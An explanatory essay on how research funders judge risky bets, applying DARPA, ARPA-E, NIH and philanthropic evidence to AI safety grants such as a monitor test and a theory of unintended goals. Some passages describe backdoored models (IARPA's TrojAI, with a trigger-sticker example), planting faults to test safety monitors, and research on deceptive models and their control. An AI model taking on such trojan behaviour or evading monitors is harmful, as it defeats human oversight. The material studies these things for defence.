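A project can meet its technical milestones and still be of no use to anyone. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this problem at DARPA. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covered 150 programmes that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. The auditors wanted to know how many had passed their technology on to military users.

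The official auditors found successes but could not calculate a reliable success rate for these years, because DARPA had defined and recorded the outcomes inconsistently. People sometimes quote a precise success rate for DARPA despite this gap in the records.

The auditors also studied ten randomly chosen programmes in detail. Two things mattered most for getting a technology into use: whether the military or companies wanted it, and whether it belonged to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Ten programmes are a small sample, but both factors were generally apparent when a programme began, so a funder could ask about them before making a grant.

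DARPA's regular reviews tracked scientific and technical progress but did not regularly assess plans for putting results to use. GAO recommended adding that assessment to the reviews, giving managers more training and sharing more technical data. The Defense Department thought its existing approach was adequate, and GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

The same gap could appear in a grant for Proposal A. The team could build all 1,000 sessions, publish accurate catch rates and pass every technical milestone even if no AI company ran the test. A funder could add a second milestone before the halfway point, such as a written commitment from one company to try the pilot on its own monitor. If no company agreed, the funder would find out about the lack of demand after nine months instead of eighteen.

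ARPA-E has a harder task than DARPA in this respect, because it has no military to buy its inventions and depends on private companies and investors. The National Academies published an evaluation of it in August 2026. According to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, the agency has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009. Those projects led to at least 173 new companies, which have raised another $15.2 billion from private investors.

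That is $3.60 of private money for each public dollar, but the $3.60 is money invested in the hope of a return, not the return itself. Some of these companies might have raised money without ARPA-E, and a few large companies could account for most of the total.

A comparison with rejected applicants is more informative. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that companies with an ARPA-E award later gained more patents and more follow-on funding than rejected applicants did. Some of that difference probably comes from the agency choosing stronger companies.

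The evaluation also found that ARPA-E's hiring had shifted towards late-career people and people from national laboratories, and away from those who had worked only in industry. It recommended measuring performance in ways that reward risk-taking, and reporting what the agency learned from projects that missed their milestones. A philanthropy that gives its staff wide discretion could see a similar shift in its hiring. If the people it hires become more cautious, the freedom to make bold grants won't be enough to produce them.

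### Exams for AI research

Government agencies have already applied this approach to AI. In 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, called for proposals for TrojAI, a programme to detect *trojans*. These are hidden faults that make a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger. An attacker might train an image model to misread any road sign that carries a particular sticker.

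The teams in TrojAI sent their detection programs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on trained models that the teams hadn't seen. Each program had to give the probability that each model contained a trojan. The institute scored the answers by *cross-entropy*, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A program that answers 50% every time scores 0.69, one that always gives 90% to the correct answer scores 0.11, and a perfect one scores zero.

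TrojAI closely resembles Proposal A, because in both, someone plants faults and counts how many a detector finds. It also has the same weakness, since a detector that finds planted trojans may miss one designed by a determined attacker. But TrojAI's separate examiner removes the risk that a team building both the monitor and the test might adjust one to suit the other, even without meaning to.

Agencies have also tried to set tests for theoretical work. DARPA's AI Quantified programme, announced in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do and ways to test them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also gives programme directors wide discretion, set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. Under the original plan, an AI system would submit each proposed action with a proof that it was safe. Separate software would check the proof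 against a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a list of safety requirements.

ARIA planned to try this in practical settings, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. That gives a very ambitious theoretical programme a possible customer and measurable results, such as whether the system keeps the grid stable and how much money it saves. But the physics of an electricity grid is fairly well understood, so success there would not show that anyone can write an adequate model of a situation involving people who might be deceived.

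### What AI safety funders would need

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that this model suits research with a definite mission, on young technologies with much room to improve, in fields where the usual institutions hold good ideas back. AI safety research fits that description fairly well. It has a mission, most of its methods are new, and companies have limited reason to pay for work that mainly benefits others.

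AI safety funders have also adopted much of the first half of the model, since one or two people can approve many of their grants, but they have adopted less of the second half. Coefficient Giving mostly relies on occasional check-ins, while ARPA-E's teams report every quarter against milestones they negotiated in advance. Few AI safety funders pay several teams to compete to reach a single measurable target.

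One reason is that many of the field's goals, such as "AI systems that share human values", have no number attached, so a team can't tell when it has finished as it could with "batteries at $250 per kilowatt-hour". Also, some of the work has no eager user. According to Wei Dai, the most neglected safety problems are those that company leaders don't understand, so a funder who insisted on existing demand would reject the projects Dai considers most important. The model therefore transfers well to Proposal A, but poorly to philosophical work on problems that no company has recognised.

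B falls between these two. AI companies would want a reliable theory of unintended goals, so B has potential users. Whether the open-entry model suits B depends mostly on whether anyone can design a useful interim test.

### A midterm for Proposal B

Suppose the funder considers four possible milestones for the end of B's first year.

| Milestone | Could a hopeless theory pass? | Could a sound theory fail? |
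|---|---|---|
| Publish two papers | Easily | Seldom |
| Prove a theorem agreed in advance | Yes, if its assumptions don't hold for real models | Yes, if the proof takes longer than expected |
| Predict which small models will develop unintended goals | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Deliver a tool that an AI company uses | Seldom | Almost always, after only a year |

The first two are easy to check but give the funder little evidence about whether the theory will work. The last would turn B into A, because to have a tool ready in 12 months, the team would have to drop the theory and build something that existing methods already allow. The third is more promising because it requires evidence about the theory itself.

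The exam doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example, B's first year costs $300,000 and the remaining two years cost $700,000, while paying for all three returns $4 of good per dollar. Let *p* be the share of all theories that pass the exam, and *s* the share of sound theories that pass. The expected cost in millions is then 0.3 + 0.7*p*, and the expected good is 4*s*. Staging beats paying for everything if

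4*s* / (0.3 + 0.7*p*) > 4, or *s* > 0.3 + 0.7*p*.

If 10% of all theories pass the exam, more than 37% of the sound ones need to pass. If half of all theories pass, that threshold rises to 65%.

Suppose an examiner trains 40 small models, and half of them develop an unintended goal. B's team predicts which ones before seeing the results. Predictions from a worthless theory would be right half the time, the same as guessing. Assume that after one year, predictions from a sound but unfinished theory would be right 70% of the time. The funder has to choose a pass mark.

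| Pass mark out of 40 | Chance that a worthless theory passes | Chance that a sound theory passes | Good per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.8% | 58% | $7.50 |
| 26 | 4% | 81% | $9.70 |
| 24 | 13% | 94% | $9.40 |

All three pass marks do much better than the $4 from funding three years of work regardless of results. The strictest does worst of the three because it rejects 42% of the sound theories to avoid spending $700,000 on a few worthless ones. Sound theories are so rare and valuable here that a funder should tolerate some false passes. A test used to stop high-stakes bets should therefore have a firm date and strict marking, but a fairly generous pass mark.

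These figures leave out the cost of the exam. A $500,000 exam taken only by B's team would cost more than B's first year. If ten teams with different theories shared the exam, each team's share would be $50,000, and the return at a pass mark of 26 would fall only from $9.70 to $8.40 per dollar. This is a good reason to copy DARPA's habit of setting several teams the same target. The examiners would need to create models with known faults and keep the answers secret. A's team does similar work for monitors, so a funder who had paid for A might already know whom to hire.

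The 70% is the weakest assumption. A sound theory might take two years to predict anything, or apply only to models far larger than those in the exam, and the funder would then wrongly stop funding it. A worthless theory might also do better than guessing, because the team could train an ordinary prediction program on hundreds of earlier models without understanding why any of those models developed unintended goals.

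The examiner can make that shortcut harder by including kinds of training the team has never seen, where patterns from old examples are less likely to hold. The funder can also require the team to write out how each prediction follows from the theory, so that outside mathematicians can check the derivation.

A funder can tell whether a milestone is turning B into A by asking who would benefit if the project ended the day after the team passed it. Companies could still use A's finished test, but B's forty correct predictions about small models would be useful to almost nobody, except as a reason to continue. If B's team starts to describe its exam results as the main benefit of the grant, or spends most of its time improving its score, the milestone has begun to replace the theory as the project's goal.

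Some teams won't be able to name any first-year result that would make them give up. Their idea may still be good, but the funder has no basis for a midterm review, so it should either pay for all three years or decline the proposal.

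## Whether one evidence standard changes what gets funded

Suppose a funder asks every applicant for the same kind of proof, with no separate budget for long shots and no review after the first year. Critics expect such a funder to support a lot of work like proposal A, the test for monitors, and very little like proposal B, the theory of unintended goals, even when B is worth more. It is easy to explain how that could happen but much harder to show that it has happened in AI safety, because a budget with little theory in it could have several other causes.

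### How a standard can exclude research or change it

Imagine a cautious funder that wants to be fairly sure every grant will do at least $3 of good per dollar. It takes the estimated value of a project, subtracts two standard errors, and pays only if the result is above 3. An evaluator in an earlier example put A at $10 per dollar with a standard error of 3, and B at $100 with a standard error of 60. The rule gives

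A: 10 − 2 × 3 = 4

B: 100 − 2 × 60 = −20.

A passes and B fails. As with shrinkage, B's team gains nothing by promising more if the uncertainty grows in proportion. For example, an estimate of $1,000 with a standard error of $600 gives −$200. The rule rejects every project whose standard error is more than half its estimate, whatever its expected value.

Shrinkage, however, never lowers a high estimate below the average of similar projects. In the earlier example, with an average of $5 and a spread of 10, it left B at $7.60, well above the bar. Subtracting standard errors has no such floor, so a vaguer estimate always counts for less. But a funder can reject a lot of theoretical work without making this mistake. If similar projects averaged only $1, shrinkage would leave B at $3.70, barely above the bar, and slightly weaker proposals would fail.

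The choice between A and B depends on how strict the rule is. A funder that subtracted only one standard error would get 7 for A and 40 for B, and would prefer B. B fails if the funder subtracts more than 1.62 standard errors, and A fails at more than 2.33.

The AI safety funders described earlier don't publish a rule like this, but a less formal requirement can have the same effect. If staff turn down anyone who can't say what success would look like after a year, B's team won't get funded, however large the potential benefit of its work.

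A standard can also change research after a team is funded. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this problem in 1991 with employees who divide their time among several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task and rewards it strongly, employees neglect the others. The employer may do better by paying a flat salary, even though this gives up a useful incentive.

A simplified version of their model shows what might happen to B. Its team has 50 working weeks a year and spends *m* of them on results that a funder can count, such as papers and small benchmarks. The other 50 − *m* weeks go to the theory. Suppose the team wants to maximise

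*a* × ln(*m*) + *b* × ln(50 − *m*),

where *a* and *b* are the weights it puts on countable results and on the theory. It has the best split when one more week would add the same amount on either side:

*a* / *m* = *b* / (50 − *m*), so *m* = 50*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the team cares four times as much about the theory as about countable results (*a* = 1, *b* = 4), it spends 40 weeks on the theory and 10 on countable results. If the funder then makes renewal depend on countable results, *a* rises to 6, and the team spends 20 weeks on the theory and 30 on countable results. The time spent on the theory falls by half, even though the funder approved the project and the researchers care about the theory as much as before.

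This happens only if the two tasks compete for time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks that testing usually speeds up understanding, and if that is true of B, some of the 30 weeks would advance the theory too. Holmström and Milgrom also saw a case for giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A funder could do this by paying an outside examiner, rather than B's team, to build the test of B's predictions.

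Researchers may also adjust their plans before they apply. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) cites a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme that funded research quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the survey, 78% said they would change their research significantly if grant agencies' demands didn't constrain them. Among other things, they would pursue more ambitious programmes and test ideas that others thought unlikely to work. People can easily overstate their ambition in a survey, so the true figure is probably lower. But if even some of them would make these changes, a funder can't discover the full effect of its standard by studying the proposals it receives.

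### Evidence from medical research

The best evidence on how reviewers treat risky research comes from medicine, because it has many grants and detailed records. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run inside a real competition at a US medical school. The school invited ideas for research on hormone-related diseases and received 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

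In the study by Boudreau and colleagues, evaluators gave very novel proposals lower scores, but they scored slightly novel proposals higher than those with no novelty. The researchers could randomly assign evaluators but not novelty, so they could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse on average.

Random assignment gave Boudreau and colleagues firmer evidence about expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, by up to 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. If only the closest experts had scored each proposal, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking. The researchers think specialists give lower scores because they notice more faults. A funder who sends B to a specialist in the theory of training might therefore get a lower score than a generalist would give, without learning whether the faults are serious.

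A rejection can also end a line of research. According to an older study that Boudreau and colleagues cite, scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that reviewers turn down.

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied risk instead of novelty, using more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015. These were the agency's standard grants for scientists who run their own laboratories. When one ends, the scientist can compete for a renewal. The researchers looked for four signs of risk in the papers from the first grant, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

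| Sign of risk in the first grant | Fall in the renewal rate, in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Some papers became highly cited and others were almost ignored | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Later researchers cited a paper but not the older work it built on | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| The scientist moved away from earlier topics or methods | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| The scientist combined topics that others in the same area did not | 4.0 | 9.5% |

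By the first measure, the renewal rate fell from about 46% to about 37%. Yet novel research was more likely to win renewal, which seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues. The two studies may have measured novelty differently, or the results may differ because NIH applicants had already passed one review. Azoulay and Greenblatt also distinguish novelty from risk. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in the 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, the idea was very new, but they could test it by looking for the bacteria in patients.

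Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the penalty for risk was too large, though some penalty might be deserved if risky projects are worse. First, among the grants that won renewal, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often. That would happen if reviewers demanded more from risky projects, because only the stronger ones would be renewed. It would also happen if reviewers treated all projects alike and a few risky ones succeeded spectacularly, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Second, the penalty was larger for new investigators, about whom reviewers know least. They argue that a sensible funder would be more willing to experiment with new investigators.

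Azoulay and Greenblatt could see which grants NIH renewed but not which scientists applied for renewal, which matters for the comparison with A and B. A scientist who has moved to a new topic may prefer a fresh grant for it, and would then look as if reviewers had denied them a renewal. On the other hand, the data exclude everyone who failed to win a first grant and every grant that led to no publications. If reviewers had already turned away the riskiest proposals, the true penalty was larger than the study found.

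NIH does run separate programmes for high-risk research. In 2021 they made 106 awards, only 1.4% as many as the standard programme.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute backs individual scientists for years at a time and tolerates early failure. In an earlier comparison, Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) found that its support encouraged more risk-taking than standard NIH grants did. This suggests that the terms of a grant affect what scientists attempt, as the model with 50 working weeks predicts. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that it doesn't prove NIH reviewers punish risk, since a patient funder could encourage boldness even if ordinary reviewers were neutral.

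### Equal scores, unequal money

Krieger and Nanda (2021), in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, studied how people chose between safe and ambitious projects in a drug company's internal competition. The company had set up the competition specifically to find breakthroughs, and it gave winners an average of about $2 million and 18 months to develop their idea. Twelve teams pitched to a panel of experts, while other employees watched online and took part in a survey.

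The employees first scored each project from 1 to 5 on five qualities: its potential to transform the field, how widely the company could use it, its feasibility, how soon it would have a prototype, and its team. The company told them to give transformational potential triple weight, and feasibility and team double weight. At the end of each session, 61 of them divided an imaginary $100 among four projects, with their own overall scores in front of them.

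Proposals A and B could do equally well in the first part of such a survey.

| Quality | Weight | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformational potential | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Breadth | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Feasibility | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Time to prototype | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Team | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 32 | 32 |

Krieger and Nanda found that employees then gave less money to projects like B. An employee who had given a project 5 for potential and 1 for time to prototype allotted it about $9.50 less than its overall score would predict. That is 38% of the $25 the average project received. The employees had agreed that these projects were promising and had instructions to value promise above everything else, but they still preferred projects without an obvious weakness.

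The employees were allocating imaginary money, and nobody knows which projects deserved it. The official panel, which was spending real money, also seemed less prone to this bias. Three of its four winners were among the employees' top four, and the fourth ranked ninth on the employees' overall score but third for transformational potential. So a small panel that takes its instructions seriously may avoid a bias that a larger crowd shows.

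Scientists, too, sometimes prefer riskier choices. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader varied the spread of reviewers' scores and asked scientists which projects they would fund. The scientists typically preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about, and this preference was strongest among those who knew the subject best. It weakened when money was tight but didn't disappear. If NIH had followed these preferences, it would have changed its decision on about one marginal project in ten.

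In these studies, reviewers mark down projects that look hard to carry out more consistently than they mark down new ideas, especially when they can fund only one project and the alternative is safer. The studies give little support to the idea that reviewers dislike anything new. B's weakness is that it also looks hard to carry out.

### What AI safety money has bought

For years people have complained that AI safety funders spend too much on tests. They often quote a count from late 2024, when someone went through Open Philanthropy's public grants database and found $28 million of technical safety grants so far that year. About $19 million of that, or 68%, had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding these, technical funding had dropped by about 80% since 2022.

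The count relied mostly on the names of grants and was made with two months left in the year. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that some approved grants were not in the database yet. Coefficient later put its technical research spending for 2024 at $46 million. If both totals cover the same kind of work, the count missed $18 million, and the share that went to evaluations was between 41% (if they got none of that money) and 80% (if they got all of it). A separate count in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Transformer, which covers AI policy, gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

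Even if the 68% figure is accurate, we can infer little from it about evidence standards, because many of the grants came from a single Open Philanthropy call for language model benchmarks. The employee also argued that tests are valuable in themselves, since clear evidence of what a model can do might persuade people to put more effort into safeguards. A preference for measurable work may have influenced the decision to issue that call, but the totals can't show whether it did.

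The 2024 figure is out of date and hard to replace. Manifund's Trace database, the obvious source, compiles about $2.8 billion of grants, but AI assigns most of its topic labels, some funders' totals are guesses, and its figures for Coefficient come from public records that omit several of the largest recent grants.

In its funder bulletin, Manifund found about $287 million of 2026 grants listed by the two funds that pay for most of Coefficient's AI work. The lists omitted $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians. These omitted grants total about $240 million, nearly as much as the listed ones. A count based on the public lists would therefore miss Resolution, which does a lot of theory and makes up 30% of the combined total.

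Coefficient names three very large grants in its own account. They went to Resolution, to Redwood for experiments on deceptive models and ways to control them, and to Epoch AI, which publishes data and benchmarks on AI progress and was granted $68 million over three years. Redwood and Epoch, whose results are easier to check, together got about $138 million, a little less than Resolution. This differs greatly from the pattern of 2024, although three grants are a poor guide to a budget of over $1 billion.

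### One supporter or broad approval

The Survival and Flourishing Fund shows more of its reasoning by publishing how much money each group of evaluators recommended for each applicant. In 2025 it had three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, alongside the simulated evaluator that averages everyone's opinions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the Freedom Track, which had three evaluators, and nothing from the simulated average. By contrast, FAR.AI, which does technical research and field-building, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average. These two results don't by themselves show that a single shared standard favours conventional research and shuts out unusual organisations.

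| Recipient | Total recommended | From the simulated average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $0 | 0% |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $676,000 | 74% |
| Eisenstat Research Program (theory) | $593,000 | $147,000 | 25% |
| James Payor (theory) | $202,000 | $63,000 | 31% |
| MATS (research training) | $289,000 | $0 | 0% |
| SecureDNA (screening of DNA orders) | $1,500,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Whole round | $34.33 million | $3.58 million | 10% |

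The other rows don't fit that conclusion. SecureDNA, whose software checks orders for synthetic DNA against dangerous sequences and is easy to test, received nothing from the average. Five small programmes in mathematical theory, run by Sam Eisenstat, James Payor, John Wentworth, David Lorell and the laboratory CORAL, received 21% of their money from it, twice the share for the whole round. Two larger theory organisations, Timaeus and PIBBSS, received almost nothing from it. For all seven together, the share was 11%, about the same as for everyone else.

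MIRI is also a poor example of unmeasurable research, since it now mainly campaigns against building superhuman AI. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were two of the six evaluators in the Main Track. They presumably could not score their own organisation, so its average would have excluded two likely supporters.

A zero can also mean that others had already met the need. Suppose the average evaluator thought MIRI's first $1.6 million would do $6 of good per dollar, further money for MIRI would do $2, and more money for FAR.AI would do $5. If no track had funded MIRI, the average evaluator would have funded it first. But once the Freedom Track had given MIRI its $1.6 million, the average evaluator would give the next dollar to FAR.AI. The published amounts would look the same if the average evaluator had always thought MIRI worthless.

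Much of the money was also conditional. MIRI could collect $1.39 million of its total, and FAR.AI $719,000, only by raising matching donations. FAR.AI had other strong backers that year, including Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). An organisation that appeals to the average evaluator probably appeals to other funders too, so projects that depend on one enthusiast have more to lose if such processes disappear.

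According to Manifund's figures, the simulated average accounted for 16% of the money in the fund's main 2026 round, up from 10%. Evaluators with their own views still directed the rest, and the Freedom Track recommended $31 million, nearly half the total.

### The $160 million exception

Resolution's existence suggests that AI safety funders don't refuse everything that lacks strong evidence. Its launch post describes a set of theoretical and experimental bets "all of which could fail", and Resolution admits that it knows of no approach that is highly likely to work by itself. Coefficient still confirmed its grant six weeks after their first conversation, according to Resolution. The grant is slightly larger than Coefficient's total spending on technical research in 2025.

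A rule that subtracted two standard errors would almost certainly have rejected this grant, so Coefficient doesn't apply anything that strict to its largest bets, or at least did not in July 2026. One decision can also greatly change the share of money going to theory, and measuring that share in June would have led to a different conclusion from measuring it in August.

But Resolution had advantages that B's team lacks. Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and had helped develop the main method companies use to train models on human feedback. Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, which had already tried its theory on models with billions of parameters. Coefficient could check these records even though it could not check whether Resolution's bets would succeed.

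A standard based on people's track records allows funding for unusual ideas from well-known researchers but makes it harder for everyone else to get funded. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that new investigators face a larger penalty for risk, which is a reason to worry about this. Resolution says that it does not plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring, and that this could reduce their opportunities. Its grant includes a small budget for funding other researchers, which might help a group like B's.

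Theory may also have become easier to fund because it became easier to do. Resolution plans to use AI systems to prove theorems and run experiments, while researchers choose the questions. It argues that this became practical only recently, as coding agents improved and AI began to make progress in research mathematics, including solving a famous Paul Erdős problem about distances between points. Theoretical work that would have needed ten years of funding might now produce checkable results in months. If so, Coefficient could have kept the same standard all along and funded theory once it met that standard.

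Resolution accepts that AI systems still lack the judgement to choose good definitions, which is the hard part of the work, and that its proofs will cover simplified cases. It therefore also plans to test the theory with experiments, so that each can expose mistakes in the other. This makes it quite different from B, whose researchers might prove theorems for a year before making any prediction. So although the grant is good evidence that a large funder will pay for uncertain theory, it is only weak evidence that the funder would pay for B.

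### Other reasons for a shortage of theory

A funder might support little theory because few people propose good theory. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and Resolution thinks the field lacks experienced researchers who could help found new groups. Loosening the evidence standard won't produce more projects if there is nobody to lead them.

Small grants seem to have the opposite problem. A $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications and funded 33. According to the Manifund bulletin, reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed proposals got nothing. One reviewer's endorsement doesn't make a project good, but the round clearly didn't have enough money for every project a reviewer liked. Similarly, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct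 them, made eight awards from more than 100 applicants in its first round.

The standard also affects which proposals funders receive. If theorists expect to be rejected, they will take other jobs, and funders will accurately report that they see few good theorists.

Grantmakers are also short of time. Coefficient calls staff time the main limit on its impact, and the people behind *We're building grantmaking.ai* argued that the whole field lacks the capacity to give money away well. A busy grantmaker can end up favouring measurable work without holding it to any special standard. Suppose A takes 20 hours to investigate and B takes 60, because its mathematics is unfamiliar. With their original expected value of $4 million each and a bar of $3 per dollar, each grant gains $1 million of good, which comes to

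A: $1 million / 20 hours = $50,000 per hour

B: $1 million / 60 hours = $17,000 per hour.

A grantmaker whose schedule is full should investigate A first. B would need an expected value of $6 million to be equally worth the time. The remedy in this case is to hire more staff or pay an outside mathematician to read B. Changing the evidence standard would achieve little.

Staff may also favour the kind of work they used to do. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes Coefficient's technical team on its page *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The programme officer Max Nadeau previously researched interpretability and how to make models robust, and the chief of staff, Ben Bateman, spent six years at GiveWell. Two people are far too few to explain a budget, and it isn't obvious how such experience would affect their decisions. Boudreau and colleagues found that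 evaluators were harsher on work close to their own, but employees at the drug company Krieger and Nanda studied were slightly more generous to projects they knew about.

Finally, the sceptics may be right about theory, in which case a budget with little theory in it is a good one. Open Philanthropy's staff cited the lack of clear progress so far as one reason for their high bar on conceptual work and moonshots. Someone who has read the proposals carefully and thinks they will fail is not applying a biased standard.

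### What records would settle it

Outsiders can't use public lists of grants to tell these explanations apart, because the lists leave out rejected proposals and the reasons for rejecting them. Funders have much better evidence in their own files.

| Explanation for little theory | What a funder would find |
|---|---|
| The evidence standard is too strict | Staff put a high value on some theory proposals, even after adjusting for doubtful estimates, but refused them for lack of proof |
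| Few good proposals exist | Few theory proposals get a high value, and openly relaxing the rules brings in no better ones |
| Staff lack time | Theory proposals often go without a full investigation, and more of them win grants after the funder hires staff |
| Staff favour familiar work | Evaluators with different training give the same proposal very different values |
| Theory is less promising | Evaluators with varied training investigate fully and still give low values |

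The Survival and Flourishing Fund could easily publish the value the simulated evaluator assigned to the *first* dollar for each applicant. Readers could then tell whether a zero reflected a low rating or a need that others had already met.

Other funders could run an experiment. They could ask all their theory applicants for an argument, and ask a random half to also propose a test that the project should pass within a year. If 40% of those who gave only an argument won grants, compared with 20% of those who also proposed a test, the difference would be more than three standard errors with 100 applicants in each half, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 30 in each half, it would be less than two standard errors. A funding call as large as the UK's Alignment Project could attract enough theorists.

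The funder would learn as much from the applicants' plans as from the decisions. If applicants who had to offer a test planned to spend 30 weeks a year preparing for it, and the others planned to spend 10, the funder would have evidence that its standard changes the research itself. The decisions would need to involve real grants, because the drug company's employees may have been more cautious with imaginary money than the panel was with the company's real money.

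## Whether funders can tell good bets from bad ones

A funder that bets without measurement relies on someone's judgement. Suppose that 1 in 400 proposals for theories like B would succeed, each costs $1 million, and a success is worth $400 million. A funder that picked at random would get $1 of good per dollar. To reach the $3 bar in the earlier examples, it would have to pick proposals with at least three times the average chance of success.

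### How well staff predict their own grants

Open Philanthropy's staff could add predictions to their grant recommendations, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examined these forecasts across all the funder's causes. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 of them. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had marked 743 as true or false.

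A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The staff were reasonably well calibrated, except on events they thought more than 90% likely. Only slightly more than half of those happened, but there were just eight of them. Events they gave a 10% chance or less happened 12% of the time, compared with an average forecast of 6%.

A calibrated forecaster may still be no help in choosing grants. Suppose half of 100 grants will succeed. One forecaster gives every grant a 50% chance. Another gives 50 grants an 80% chance and the other 50 a 20% chance, and 40 of the first group and 10 of the second succeed. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can help a funder choose, because that forecaster has *discrimination*, the ability to separate likely successes from likely failures.

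The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25. The second scores

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. The score breaks down into

calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination,

where uncertainty is the score for giving every event the average success rate, about 0.25 here. Prieto puts discrimination at 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of only about 0.004. A forecaster would show the same discrimination by sorting predictions into two equal piles, with 69% of one pile and 31% of the other coming true.

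That shows some skill, but not much. Prieto notes that staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes, so they might do better with more effort. A funder could also ask an AI system to forecast the same outcomes and compare the scores. One commenter on Chen's questions for grantmakers considers AI systems already "superhuman at forecasting".

The staff member who made a prediction usually also scored it, and 45% of the predictions that had come due had no true-or-false verdict. Both could make the results look better than they should.

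More importantly for B, staff mostly predicted things like hiring, renewals and experts' opinions. They might forecast accurately whether B's team will publish two papers and still have no idea whether its theory will work. Checking the 1% estimate would take an enormous number of similar bets. After 800 of them, costing $800 million, a funder would expect eight successes if the true chance were 1% and four if it were 0.5%. With a true chance of 0.5%, it would still get eight or more about 5% of the time.

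Only 13% of the forecasts were for four or more years ahead. These were about as accurate as the shorter-range ones, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that seemed hard. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for older forecasts of ten years or more and learned little from them, partly because many were too vague to score.

### What became of some early bets

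Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked what had happened to 23 of the fund's grants, worth about $804,000, at least two years after it made them. He searched the web for each grantee's work and compared it with what he thought the fund could have expected. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
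| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, which he found disappointing at first but thought might be about right for a fund taking risks. By number of grants, the rate was 48%. It would be 74% if all six grants with little information had succeeded. That is conceivable, because when he followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

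Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better, which supports considering track records. But Sempere didn't examine rejected applicants, so he couldn't tell whether the fund had chosen better than chance. He also mostly judged outputs. For example, one grant went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and his average views grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere counted this as better than expected, but noted that nobody knew how many viewers had become researchers or donors.

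He kept most of his verdicts private because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. That is considerate, but it makes the failures harder for other funders to learn from.

### Reviewers' scores and later results

The largest test of reviewers' judgement is a 2015 analysis of more than 130,000 standard grants funded between 1980 and 2008 by NIH, the US medical research agency. It compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution. Grants that scored about 10 percentile points worse produced 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. So reviewers seemed to notice something that an applicant's CV didn't show, especially about the biggest successes.

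*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) re-examined the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth, since NIH seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in output. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% led to no citations.

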